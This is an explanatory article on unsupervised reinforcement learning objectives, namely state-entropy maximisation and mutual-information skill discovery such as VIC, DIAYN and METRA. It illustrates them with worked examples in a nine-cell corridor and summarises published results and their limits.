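# State Coverage and Skill Discovery Objectives: What They Reward and What Agents Learn

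## Training an agent without a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A designer usually writes the reward to express a task, such as scoring points in a video game or making a robot walk forwards. In unsupervised reinforcement learning there is no task, and a formula computes the reward from the agent's own experience. Some of these formulas reward the agent for visiting many different states, others for learning many behaviours that an observer could tell apart. Researchers hope that an agent that has already learned to get around its world will learn real tasks faster.

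### States, actions and episodes

In reinforcement learning, the agent picks an action at each step, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a position on a grid, the joint angles of a robot, or a camera image. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, which can mean passing up the largest immediate reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a crowd earns reward at once, but when the battery is low, the drone does better over the whole mission by leaving to recharge.

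Training usually runs in episodes. An episode ends when the game is over, when the robot falls, or after a fixed number of steps, and the environment then returns the agent to a start state. Because of this reset, the agent can only reach states that it can get to from a start state within one episode, and damage it does in one episode does not carry over to the next.

A simple example is a corridor of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. The agent starts each episode in cell 5 and makes four moves, each of them left, stay or right. Four moves are just enough to reach either end. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible sequences of moves but only nine cells to end in. Nineteen of the sequences end in cell 5, and only one ends in cell 9, so an agent that moves at random reaches cell 9 about once in 81 episodes.

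### Two stages, and the reasons for them

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned the usual procedure into a benchmark. In the first stage, the agent controls a simulated body for up to two million steps without seeing a task reward. It learns from an intrinsic reward, which is computed from the agent's own experience. In the second stage, the experimenters introduce an extrinsic reward for a downstream task, train the same network for another 100,000 steps, and measure how well it does the task. The benchmark has three bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm) with four tasks each. The walker's tasks are to stand, walk, run and flip.

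The second stage can take other forms. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) selects the learned behaviour that already earns the most reward on the task and trains it further. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) freezes the learned behaviours and trains a controller that only chooses which one to run. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), combines the two stages. Its choices on the task shape the experience from which it learns behaviours, and those behaviours in turn change what it can choose.

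Laskin and colleagues cite the narrowness of existing agents as their motive. Reinforcement learning had produced agents that played Atari or Go very well but could do only the task they had trained on. Meanwhile, vision and language models pre-trained on unlabelled data had started to learn new tasks from few examples, so it was natural to look for a similar kind of pre-training for agents.

Eysenbach and colleagues add more practical reasons. In many tasks the agent is rewarded only at a goal, which it must first find by chance. In the corridor, a random agent has a one-in-81 chance of doing so, and each extra cell on either side, with an extra move to match, divides that chance by three. Sometimes the reward is a human judgement, which costs money, while running the simulator costs almost nothing. It is also hard to write a reward function that produces the intended behaviour. In an unfamiliar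 environment, it may be unclear which tasks an agent could learn. On rare rewards, *SEMDICE* (2025) argues that a policy that visits all states about equally will soon find a reward, wherever the task puts it.

These savings depend on whether the pre-training steps are counted. In the benchmark, the first stage can be twenty times as long as the second. Eysenbach and colleagues left the pre-training steps out of their learning curves, assuming either that steps without task reward can be ignored or that many tasks share the same pre-training. Where neither is true, training on the task from the beginning may well take fewer steps in total.

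### Measuring spread and difference

The state distribution of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P_t^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $P_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy π is in state s at step t. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1−γ makes the values of ρ(s) add up to one. If a task's reward r(s) depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is the sum of ρ(s)r(s) over all states. Two policies with the same state distribution therefore do equally well on every such task, even if their movements look different.

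If episodes have a fixed length, the state distribution can instead be a plain average over the steps. A corridor agent that starts in cell 5 and always moves right spends one step in each of cells 5 through 9, so its state distribution assigns probability 1/5 to each.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s)\ln p(s)$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and an even spread over n outcomes has entropy ln n. The state distribution has entropy 0 for the agent that always stays in cell 5 and ln 5 = 1.61 for the agent that always moves right. The maximum for nine cells is ln 9 = 2.20. The random agent's distribution of final cells has an entropy of 1.90 nats, which is fairly close to the maximum even though that agent seldom reaches either end, because entropy is not very sensitive to a few rare states.

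A skill is a policy run with one fixed value of an extra input z. A single network, π(a|s,z), holds all the skills, and changing z changes the behaviour. Usually, the training program draws a value of z at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. This value can be a number from a list or a continuous vector.

Mutual information then expresses how much seeing the state tells an observer about which skill is running. There are two ways to write it, and they always give the same number:

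$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S\mid Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S)$$

The left-hand form is high when states vary a lot across the whole set of skills and very little within any one skill. The right-hand form is an observer's uncertainty about z minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses both forms, with S as the state in which a behaviour ends.

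Suppose the corridor agent has two equally likely skills, one that always ends in cell 1 and one that always ends in cell 9. The final cell identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Nine equally likely skills that end in nine different cells give ln 9 = 2.20 nats. Adding a tenth skill cannot raise the mutual information further, because the corridor has only nine cells.

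Duplicate skills add nothing either. Gregor and colleagues discuss a case with three behaviours, two of which always end in the same state, and conclude that the agent really has two options. If the agent picks each behaviour a third of the time, the mutual information is 0.64 nats. If it picks the behaviour with the unique end state half the time and splits the other half between the duplicates in any proportion, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options.

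The mutual information between skill and state depends on which states are counted. VIC uses the final state, whereas DIAYN, the method of *Diversity is All You Need*, uses every state along the way, a contrast that Murphy also draws. For the two skills that walk to opposite ends, the mutual information drops from 0.69 nats for the final state to 0.55 nats over all visited states, because one visited state in five is the start cell, which gives no information about the skill.

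In larger environments, these quantities are impossible to compute exactly. The standard remedy is to train a second network, the discriminator q(z|s), to predict the skill from a state. The reward then depends on how good its predictions are.

Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent can achieve, from a given state, between its choices and the states that follow. With four moves, the corridor agent can reach cells 1 to 9 from cell 5, so its empowerment there is ln 9. From cell 1 it can reach only cells 1 to 5, so its empowerment is ln 5.

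### Three questions in one phrase

Gregor and colleagues describe their method as maximising "the number of different states an agent can reliably reach". Such descriptions, often shortened to "reach as many distinguishable states as possible", combine three questions into what sounds like one goal: whether the agent visits more states, whether an observer can tell its behaviours apart, and whether it gains usable capabilities. The corridor example shows that the first two questions can have different answers.

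| Skill set in the corridor | Cells visited over many episodes | I(S;Z), final cell |
|---|---|---|
| Two skills, both moving at random | 9 | 0 |
| Two skills, ending in cells 4 and 6 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Two skills, ending in cells 1 and 9 | 9 | 0.69 |
| Nine skills, each ending in its own cell | 9 | 2.20 |

The random pair eventually visits the whole corridor, but z has no influence on where it goes. The pair that steps one cell to either side and stops there visits only three cells, yet it earns exactly as much mutual information as the pair that walks to the ends. When they introduced DIAYN, Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. Adding skills pushes the agent outwards in the corridor, but only because the nearby cells run out. A robot with dozens of joint angles has enormously many slightly different states close to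 where it starts.

One difficulty with coverage is that someone has to decide what counts as a different state. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, point out that an agent rewarded for reaching every possible state could find new joint positions indefinitely without ever exploring the room. Experimenters therefore usually divide a few chosen variables, such as the robot's position on the floor, into bins and count how many the agent reaches. How meaningful the resulting figure is depends on which variables they choose.

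Capability is harder to assess, and a good score on the other two questions does not guarantee it. The nine-skill set in the table has full coverage and the highest mutual information the corridor allows, but its skill for cell 9 may have trained only in cells 5 to 9. In that case, training has not determined what the skill will do if a task starts the agent in cell 3. The same problem arises if a controller has to send the agent to cell 9 and then back to cell 5, because the skill that ends in cell 5 has never started from cell 9.

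In a 2026 study, Park, Oh and colleagues found this failure in a simulated robot trained with METRA, always from the same spot on the floor. When they moved the starting point and ran the same z, the robot no longer followed a consistent path. They conclude that maximising state coverage is "a necessary but insufficient condition" for skills that carry over to many tasks. "Necessary" seems too strong for any single task (standing still needs very little coverage), but it is reasonable when the task is unknown and could lie anywhere. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine also proved that, even with better training, skills chosen purely for mutual information do not, in general, include the best policy for every possible reward.

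Coverage, distinguishability and capability are measured differently, so a paper that reports only one of them leaves the other questions unanswered. Coverage is measured by counting bins, and distinguishability in nats or by the discriminator's accuracy. The natural measure of capability is reward on downstream tasks, which Laskin and colleagues chose for their benchmark, partly because they saw no general way to measure the diversity of the data an agent collects.

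The methods fall into three families, according to what they reward. State-entropy methods reward a policy for spreading its time evenly over the states. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan et al., 2018) analyses this objective. Methods based on distinguishable skills, with VIC and DIAYN as the standard examples, reward an agent when the states it reaches reveal which skill it is running. Distance methods such as METRA reward skills for travelling far in different directions. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. In the corridor, cells 4 and 6 are two steps apart and cells 1 and 9 are eight steps apart, a difference that mutual information does not measure.

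## Rewarding an even spread over states

The most direct way to make an agent visit many states is to reward it for spreading its visits evenly. Hazan and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises $H(d_{\pi})$, the entropy of its state distribution $d_{\pi}$. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm cannot maximise this entropy directly, because it needs a reward for each state that does not change with the policy, but here the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already goes there.

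### Easy over distributions, hard over policies

Entropy is concave in the state distribution, meaning that the entropy of a blend of two distributions is at least the same blend of their entropies. The distributions an agent can achieve form a convex set, so any blend of two achievable distributions is also achievable. Together, these properties make any local maximum of entropy the overall maximum. For a small environment with known rules, standard convex optimisation therefore finds the most even achievable distribution. The agent produces this distribution by following the policy π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s), where d(s,a) is the share of time it spends taking action a in state s, and d(s) is the total share of time it spends in s.

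The entropy of the state distribution is not concave in the policy's action probabilities. The chance of reaching a state is a product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way, so averaging two policies does not average their state distributions. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example, and a shortened version of the corridor shows it too. If the agent makes only two moves, each left or right, it ends in cell 3, 5 or 7. One policy goes left from cell 5 with probability 1/3, always left from cell 4, and left from cell 6 with probability 1/2. This policy and its mirror image each end in the three cells with equal probability. A policy with the average of their action probabilities ends in cells 3 and 7 with probability 3/8 each and in cell 5 with probability 1/4. The entropy of its final cell is 1.08 nats, compared with 1.10 for each of the original policies.

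The loss is small, but it removes the general guarantee that gradually improving a policy leads to the best one. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems of this kind, which become convex after a change of variables. The agent can combine the two policies without any loss by flipping a coin at the start of each episode and following the chosen policy to the end. It then still ends in each cell a third of the time.

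### Building a mixture, round by round

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm uses this kind of mixture. It starts with any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current mixture and estimate its state distribution d.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy at d. Up to a constant, this is −ln d(s), which is high for rarely visited states.
3. Train a new policy on that reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
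4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of the older policies by 1−η.

The reward stays fixed during step 3, so an ordinary algorithm can do the training. The scheme is a version of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique that maximises a concave function by solving a series of linear problems.

Suppose the state is the agent's final cell in the nine-cell corridor with four moves, and the first policy is random. The state entropy is then 1.90 nats, equivalent to an even spread over e^1.90 = 6.7 cells. The maximum is 2.20 nats. The reward −ln d(s) is 4.39 at either end cell and 1.45 at the centre, so under the best policy the agent walks straight to an end, say cell 9. If η is 0.1, the share of cell 9 rises to exactly 1/9 and its reward drops to 2.20. Cell 1 now has the highest reward, 4.50, so under the next policy the agent walks left.

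| Share of episodes ending in cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.90 |
| After one round | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| After two rounds | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.09 |

In the third round, the highest reward is at cells 2 and 8, so the new policy stops one cell short of an end. If the shares become equal, the reward is 2.20 in every cell and every policy earns the same.

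### How much experience the guarantees need

Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture gets within any chosen error ε of the maximum. For a smooth objective, meaning one whose slope changes gradually, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, since −ln d(s) grows without limit as the share of a state approaches zero. They therefore add a small constant σ to d(s) inside the logarithm. This can shift the entropy by up to σ times the number of states |S|, so σ has to shrink as |S| grows, and the smaller σ is, the more rounds the proof requires:

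$$T \ge \frac{40\,|S|}{0.1\,\varepsilon^{2}}\,\ln\frac{\ln|S|}{0.1\,\varepsilon}$$

For nine states and an error of 0.1 nats, this is about 1.9 million rounds, each with its own training run. The corridor example reached about that error in two rounds, so the bound is extremely loose in easy cases. When the agent also has to learn the rules of the environment, the number of episodes grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, as |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)²) + |S|³/ε⁶, where |A| is the number of actions. Halving the error multiplies the second term by 64.

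*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) later lowered these figures. It treats the problem as a game between a forecaster, which predicts from past counts which states and actions will come up, and a sampler, which gets more reward for visiting those to which the forecaster gave low probability. Each round needs only one episode because the method no longer has to estimate the state distribution accurately every time. For episodes of L steps, the best version needs on the order of L²|S||A|/ε² + L⁸|S|⁴|A|/ε episodes. The first term grows linearly with the number of states, but ignoring constants and logarithms, it is larger than the second only when ε is below 1/(L⁶|S|³), which is about three ten-millionths of a nat for the corridor.

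These bounds are useless for camera images, where the number of possible states is astronomical. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) replace the number of states in the bound with the number of features. They assume that known features describe each state and action, and that these features and one unknown matrix determine the probability of every transition. The agent only has to learn the matrix, and it gets a bonus for trying feature combinations it has rarely seen. The number of episodes needed grows as 1/ε⁴. Reusing old episodes reduces this to 1/ε², with an extra error that depends on the class of policies.

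The result applies to an entropy with a fixed smoothing constant, and the bound gets worse as that constant shrinks. To stay close to the true entropy, the constant would have to shrink as the number of states grows, so the bound would again depend on the number of states.

An agent can also have near-maximal entropy and still miss a state entirely. If it spreads its visits evenly over eight of the nine corridor cells, its entropy is only 0.12 nats lower than if it covered all nine, yet it never sees the ninth cell and would fail any task there. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that maximising visitation entropy takes less experience than reward-free exploration, in which the agent must learn enough to solve whatever task comes later. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) cites a result that exploring with a maximum-entropy policy takes a number of samples that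 grows with the fifth power of the number of states. The paper replaces entropy with a log-barrier objective, which sums the logarithms of each state's share of visits, so the penalty for neglecting a state has no limit. Hazan and colleagues had already suggested that a related measure, the divergence of an even distribution from the agent's own, might force more uniform coverage, and they used it in their experiments.

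### One policy or many

In the corridor, the mixture of policies covers the cells evenly, but the policy from the second round only walks to cell 1. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is a general problem. Once the reward is fixed, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so a method that alternates between computing a reward and training on it need not end with a single exploratory policy. A user who keeps only the last network may get an agent that heads for whichever states were rare in the last round.

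Keeping all the networks takes a lot of memory. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) note in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* that averaging the networks' weights generally doesn't produce a meaningful policy. They also study exploration under safety limits, where a guarantee about the average over all rounds can hold even when some rounds break the limits, because more cautious rounds offset them. Their method trains one policy throughout and penalizes it for breaking the limits. For environments with finitely many states, they prove that the final policy comes close to the highest entropy possible within the limits.

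EVE, the method in Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, also produces a single policy, one that chooses its actions partly at random. It computes this policy from the environment's transition probabilities, so the agent does not have to act in the environment to count its visits to states. However, the method needs those probabilities, or a learned model of them, and assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Adamczyk and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds.

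### Versions for robots and images

With continuous positions or camera images, the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so counting visits does not work. State marginal matching, a method from Lee and colleagues, instead trains a density model q(s), a network that estimates how common a state is in the agent's experience. The designer chooses a target distribution p*(s), and the reward is ln p*(s) − ln q(s). With an even target, maximising this reward amounts to maximising state entropy. A roboticist can instead give dangerous states a low target probability.

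The policy and the density model must each adapt as the other changes. In a small grid world, Lee and colleagues found that both alternated between the left and right halves when each was updated using only the other's latest version. The remedy is to update each using the average of the other's past versions, and to have the final agent draw one of the past policies at random in each episode. On a simulated robot arm, the resulting agent found hidden goals in a quarter as many episodes as the best competing method. Some skill-discovery methods use state marginal matching as a first stage.

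Density models do less well with images. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, gave an agent five million steps of pre-training with a reward for rare images, and it then learned tasks no better than an agent without pre-training. They suspect that the density of raw pixels is too hard to model. Their alternative, APT, does without a density model. An encoder network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers z, and the reward then depends on the distance from z to its k nearest neighbours $z^{(j)}$ among other recent experience:

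$$r = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert z - z^{(j)}\rVert^{\,n}\right)$$

Here n is the number of dimensions of z. If the nearest neighbours are far away, the agent has rarely visited this region, and the reward is high. After pre-training with this reward and further training on the game score, APT reached human-level performance in 12 Atari games.

This estimate takes distance into account, which the entropy of binned states does not. Two corridor skills that end in cells 4 and 6 have the same binned entropy and mutual information as two that end in cells 1 and 9. Nearest-neighbour estimates increase as the points spread out, by ln 2 per dimension when all distances double, so an agent with this reward has some incentive to go further. But the estimate uses distances between encoded images, and two images that look very different may come from states only one step apart.

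More recent methods build on this estimate. *APS* (2021) adds successor features, which predict what the agent will encounter later, to APT. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a fixed encoder, so the distance between any two states, and therefore the reward, stays stable during training. *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the estimate to a more general kind of entropy and uses it to collect training data for other agents. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds state entropy to a task reward.

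None of these practical methods has the guarantee of the original algorithm. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, say that Frank-Wolfe schemes do not scale to deep reinforcement learning. They also criticise novelty rewards in general, because the reward changes while the policy trains on it. Their own agent picks a rarely visited state as a goal and then learns to reach it, which gives it a stable task. Rarity alone is a bad way to pick the goal. In their example of two unconnected rooms, an agent that starts in the first room and always aims for the least visited tile will choose one in the second, which it cannot reach. SUN therefore multiplies a goal's novelty by an estimate of how reachable it is.

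### Spreading over states and acting at random

The phrase "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" usually refers to something else. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, adds the entropy of the agent's action choice to the task reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this type of objective, which in its usual form is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

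The number α sets the weight of the second term. That term rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action in each state unpredictable, wherever the actions lead. In the corridor, the two kinds of entropy rank agents quite differently:

| Corridor agent | Action entropy, sum over four moves | State entropy, all visited cells |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 4.39 | 1.54 |
| Always moves right | 0 | 1.61 |
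| Picks a side at random, then keeps walking | 0.69 | 2.16 |

The random agent has the highest possible action entropy but the lowest state entropy of the three, because most of its moves cancel out. To visit states evenly, an agent has to act with purpose most of the time. Adamczyk and colleagues found the same in a grid world with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start. The policy with the most even visits was far from random, since it had to avoid the cliff to keep exploring.

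Tiapkin and colleagues also study a third quantity, the entropy of whole trajectories. When moves have no random outcomes, as in the corridor, this entropy equals the sum of the action entropies along the way. The random agent's trajectory entropy is ln 81, or 4.39 nats, because its 81 possible sequences of moves are equally likely.

### How far the pressure to spread goes

Rewarding state entropy pushes an agent outwards, because the reward for a region drops as it becomes familiar and the next policy goes somewhere else. Bonuses for rare states or for prediction errors do this too, but Lee and colleagues point out that in a predictable environment those bonuses shrink to zero, and nothing then keeps the agent exploring. By contrast, a policy or mixture of policies that has maximised state entropy keeps visiting the whole range of states after training ends.

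The agent has no incentive to change once it reaches the most even distribution it can achieve, which is often still uneven. If every visited cell counts, the corridor agent spends at least a fifth of its time in cell 5, because every episode starts there. Its most even distribution, shown in the last line of the table, is 0.2 for cell 5 and 0.1 for each other cell. The reward is then 1.61 in cell 5 and 2.30 elsewhere, but no policy can exploit the difference. The gain from each additional cell also shrinks as the agent covers more of them. Going from 9 evenly visited cells to 10 adds 0.11 nats, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds 0.001.

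The state distribution is averaged over episodes, so it can be even when the agent explores very little in each one. The agent in the last line of the table sees only five cells per episode. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a more extreme case with three states. One opening action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works, but every policy that maximises state entropy goes to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there. The example is artificial, but it shows that an agent can visit states evenly across episodes without finding out how the environment works. One response is to maximise the entropy of each trajectory. Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) do this in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* by letting the agent's next move depend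 on where it has already been in the episode.

The choice of variables probably matters more than any of this. Hazan and colleagues tested their algorithm on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. To estimate the state density, they reduced it to seven dimensions, two for position on the floor (16 bins each) and five for random combinations of the remaining variables (15 bins each). An even spread over the floor bins contributes at most 2 ln 16 ≈ 5.5 nats of entropy, while an even spread over the other five dimensions contributes up to 5 ln 15 ≈ 13.5 nats. An agent that stayed in one spot and spread evenly over those five dimensions, if its body allowed it, would therefore score far higher than one that covered the whole floor in a single posture. The imbalance would be much greater with all the joint angles and velocities at full resolution. The objective gives no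 special weight to travel, although the robot did reach more distinct floor positions as the mixture grew.

Random images can take up an agent's exploration in the same way. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen of static because every frame is new. Whether a state-entropy reward is vulnerable depends on where the noise is. Lee and colleagues put a cell with unpredictable exits where two hallways cross in a grid world. Agents with other exploration rewards spent too much time there, while the state-entropy agent still spread its visits evenly, because staying in one cell lowers the reward for being there.

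This protection fails when the noise is part of the state. *CIG* (2026) describes a maze in which a robot can randomly recolour the walls any number of times without moving. If the state is the camera image, each recolouring produces a new state. A thousand equally likely colourings could add as much as 6.9 nats of entropy, more than an even spread over Ant's 256 floor bins gives. Adamczyk and colleagues warn that EVE is not well suited to noisy-TV problems.

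An encoder may help, depending on its training. Liu and Abbeel train theirs to give similar codes to copies of an image that differ by small shifts and changes of colour, so it would probably ignore some of the recolouring. The designer's choice of image changes then determines what counts as a new state. Sensor noise raises the same difficulty even when nothing in the environment is random. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) considers a robot that perceives its surroundings through sensors and cameras and cannot observe its true position. The simple approach is to maximise the entropy of its observations, but the robot can do that by collecting varied readings in one place.

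## Rewarding skills that can be told apart

The mutual information between skill and state, H(S) − H(S|Z), includes only variation in the state that depends on the skill z. Random variation, such as randomly coloured walls, can take up a state-entropy agent's exploration, but it cancels out here because it adds equally to the entropy of all states together, H(S), and the entropy within each skill, H(S|Z).

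### From mutual information to a reward

Mutual information compares how often a skill and a state occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(s,z)}{p(s)\,p(z)}\right]$$

The average is over the skills and states that come up in training. Writing the joint probability p(s,z) as p(s)p(z|s) cancels p(s), and writing it as p(z)p(s|z) cancels p(z). This gives the two entropy forms introduced earlier, known as the reverse form and the forward form:

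$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)\big]=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(s\mid z)-\ln p(s)\big]=H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$$

The reverse form is easier to turn into a reward because it contains the prior p(z), the probability of picking each skill, which the training program sets. The forward form instead contains p(s), which is as hard to estimate here as in state-entropy methods.

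The reverse form still has one unknown, the posterior p(z|s), which is the probability of each skill given the state. To compute it exactly, one would have to know how often every skill visits every state. The discriminator q(z|s) takes its place, and this substitution can only lower the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)\big]=I(S;Z)-\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

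The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The left-hand side, called the variational bound, is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. Gregor and colleagues took it from *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), which used it to estimate empowerment. Training the discriminator raises the bound towards the mutual information, and training the policy also raises the bound. Because both networks are trained to increase the same quantity, Eysenbach and colleagues call the process a cooperative game and expect it to be more stable than methods in which two networks compete.

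The quantity inside the average on the left is the agent's reward, ln q(z|s) − ln p(z). With N equally likely skills it equals ln q(z|s) + ln N:

| Probability the discriminator gives the running skill | Reward with 2 skills | Reward with 50 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 3.81 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.22 |
| 10% | −1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2% | −3.22 | 0 |

With two skills, the agent earns 0.69 nats when the discriminator is certain of the right skill, 0.59 when it is 90% confident, and 0 when it does no better than chance. If the two skills always end in different cells but the discriminator has only learned to be 90% confident, the reward is 0.59 while the mutual information is 0.69, and more discriminator training closes the gap. If instead the skills overlap, so that a 90% confident discriminator is wrong one time in ten, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37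 nats. This equals the mutual information, so only a change in the skills can raise it.

### VIC with a list of skills

Gregor and colleagues call a skill an option, and its policy includes a special action that ends it. Besides a number or a continuous vector, z can be a string of n binary digits, which allows 2ⁿ skills. One round of the first VIC algorithm, the explicit version, goes as follows:

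1. Pick a skill z from the prior p(z).
2. Follow π(a|s,z) until the skill ends.
3. Let the discriminator predict z from the start state and the final state, and compute the reward ln q − ln p.
4. Train the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Train the discriminator to give the skill that was actually running a higher probability.
6. Make the skill more likely in the prior if its reward was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower.

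As a baseline, the program keeps a running average of the reward from each start state. This average also estimates the empowerment there. If the list has 30 equally likely skills and the final state narrows the choice to three, the reward is ln(30/3) = ln 10, so the list contains about ten groups of skills that end in different states.

The first test used 30 skills in a grid world, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. After each step, the environment had a 20% chance of pushing the agent in a random direction. Gregor and colleagues kept the prior uniform, so they skipped step 6. Each skill had a 5% chance of ending at every step, so skills lasted about 20 steps on average. After training, the skills went to different small areas of the grid, despite the pushes.

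A second grid showed why a skill should respond to the states the agent reaches. Earlier work on empowerment, including Mohamed and Rezende's, had measured the mutual information between a sequence of actions fixed in advance and the final state. In Gregor and colleagues' trap grid, a narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent in place, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon loses track of the colour it is on and falls into the trap.

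Gregor and colleagues computed the exact empowerment of each cell for fixed sequences of one to six actions. In the square, empowerment was low and fell as the sequences got longer. An agent that used this measure to find places with many options would stay in the corridor. But a policy that observes the state before each move can cross the square safely, and the number of cells it can reach grows quadratically with the number of moves. VIC learned skills that ended in different parts of the square.

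These experiments used small grids and simple linear models. When Gregor and colleagues substituted neural networks, training failed until they alternated between updating the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. With continuous skills, only some runs succeeded. They attribute these problems to a noisy reward that keeps changing as the discriminator learns. They also found that the algorithm rarely explored unfamiliar states.

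### VIC without a list

With N skills, the mutual information is at most ln N, so 30 skills can never show more than 30 distinct end states. Kwon (2020) points out in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that it is hard to choose a good N without knowing how many states there are and how the environment behaves.

Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm, the implicit version, does without the list and treats the agent's moves themselves as the skill. A policy π_p acts without being told where to go. After the episode, a second network, π_q, receives the final observation as well and learns to predict each move that π_p made. The reward adds up how much the final observation helped:

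$$r=\sum_{t}\Big[\ln\pi_q(a_t\mid \text{history},\,s_f)-\ln\pi_p(a_t\mid \text{history})\Big]$$

Here $s_f$ is the final observation, and the history is everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. The reward is high if few of the agent's other likely sequences of moves would have ended in the same place.

In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that moves at random follows each of the 81 sequences with probability 1/81. Only one sequence ends in cell 9, so all four moves can be inferred from that final cell, and the reward is ln 81 = 4.39. Nineteen sequences end in cell 5, so a perfect π_q gives the sequence the agent took a probability of 1/19, and the reward is ln(81/19) = 1.45. Hazan and colleagues' state-entropy algorithm gives the same rewards for these two cells. When moves have no random outcomes, the sequence of moves determines the final state, so H(S|Z) is zero and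 the mutual information equals the entropy of the final states.

This version is easier to train, because π_q can learn from any episode, including random ones, and always has real moves to predict. Gregor and colleagues report results in several environments:

- In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms with narrow doors, a random agent typically ends about five cells from its start after 25 moves and seldom gets through a door. The trained agent went straight through the doors, and its end points covered the reachable cells almost evenly. The mutual information averaged 6.0 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 403 end states.
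- In a three-dimensional scene that the agent saw only as small colour images, 12 moves gave 5.4 nats, or about 221 end states.
- In a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks that the agent could push, 15 moves gave 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 end states.

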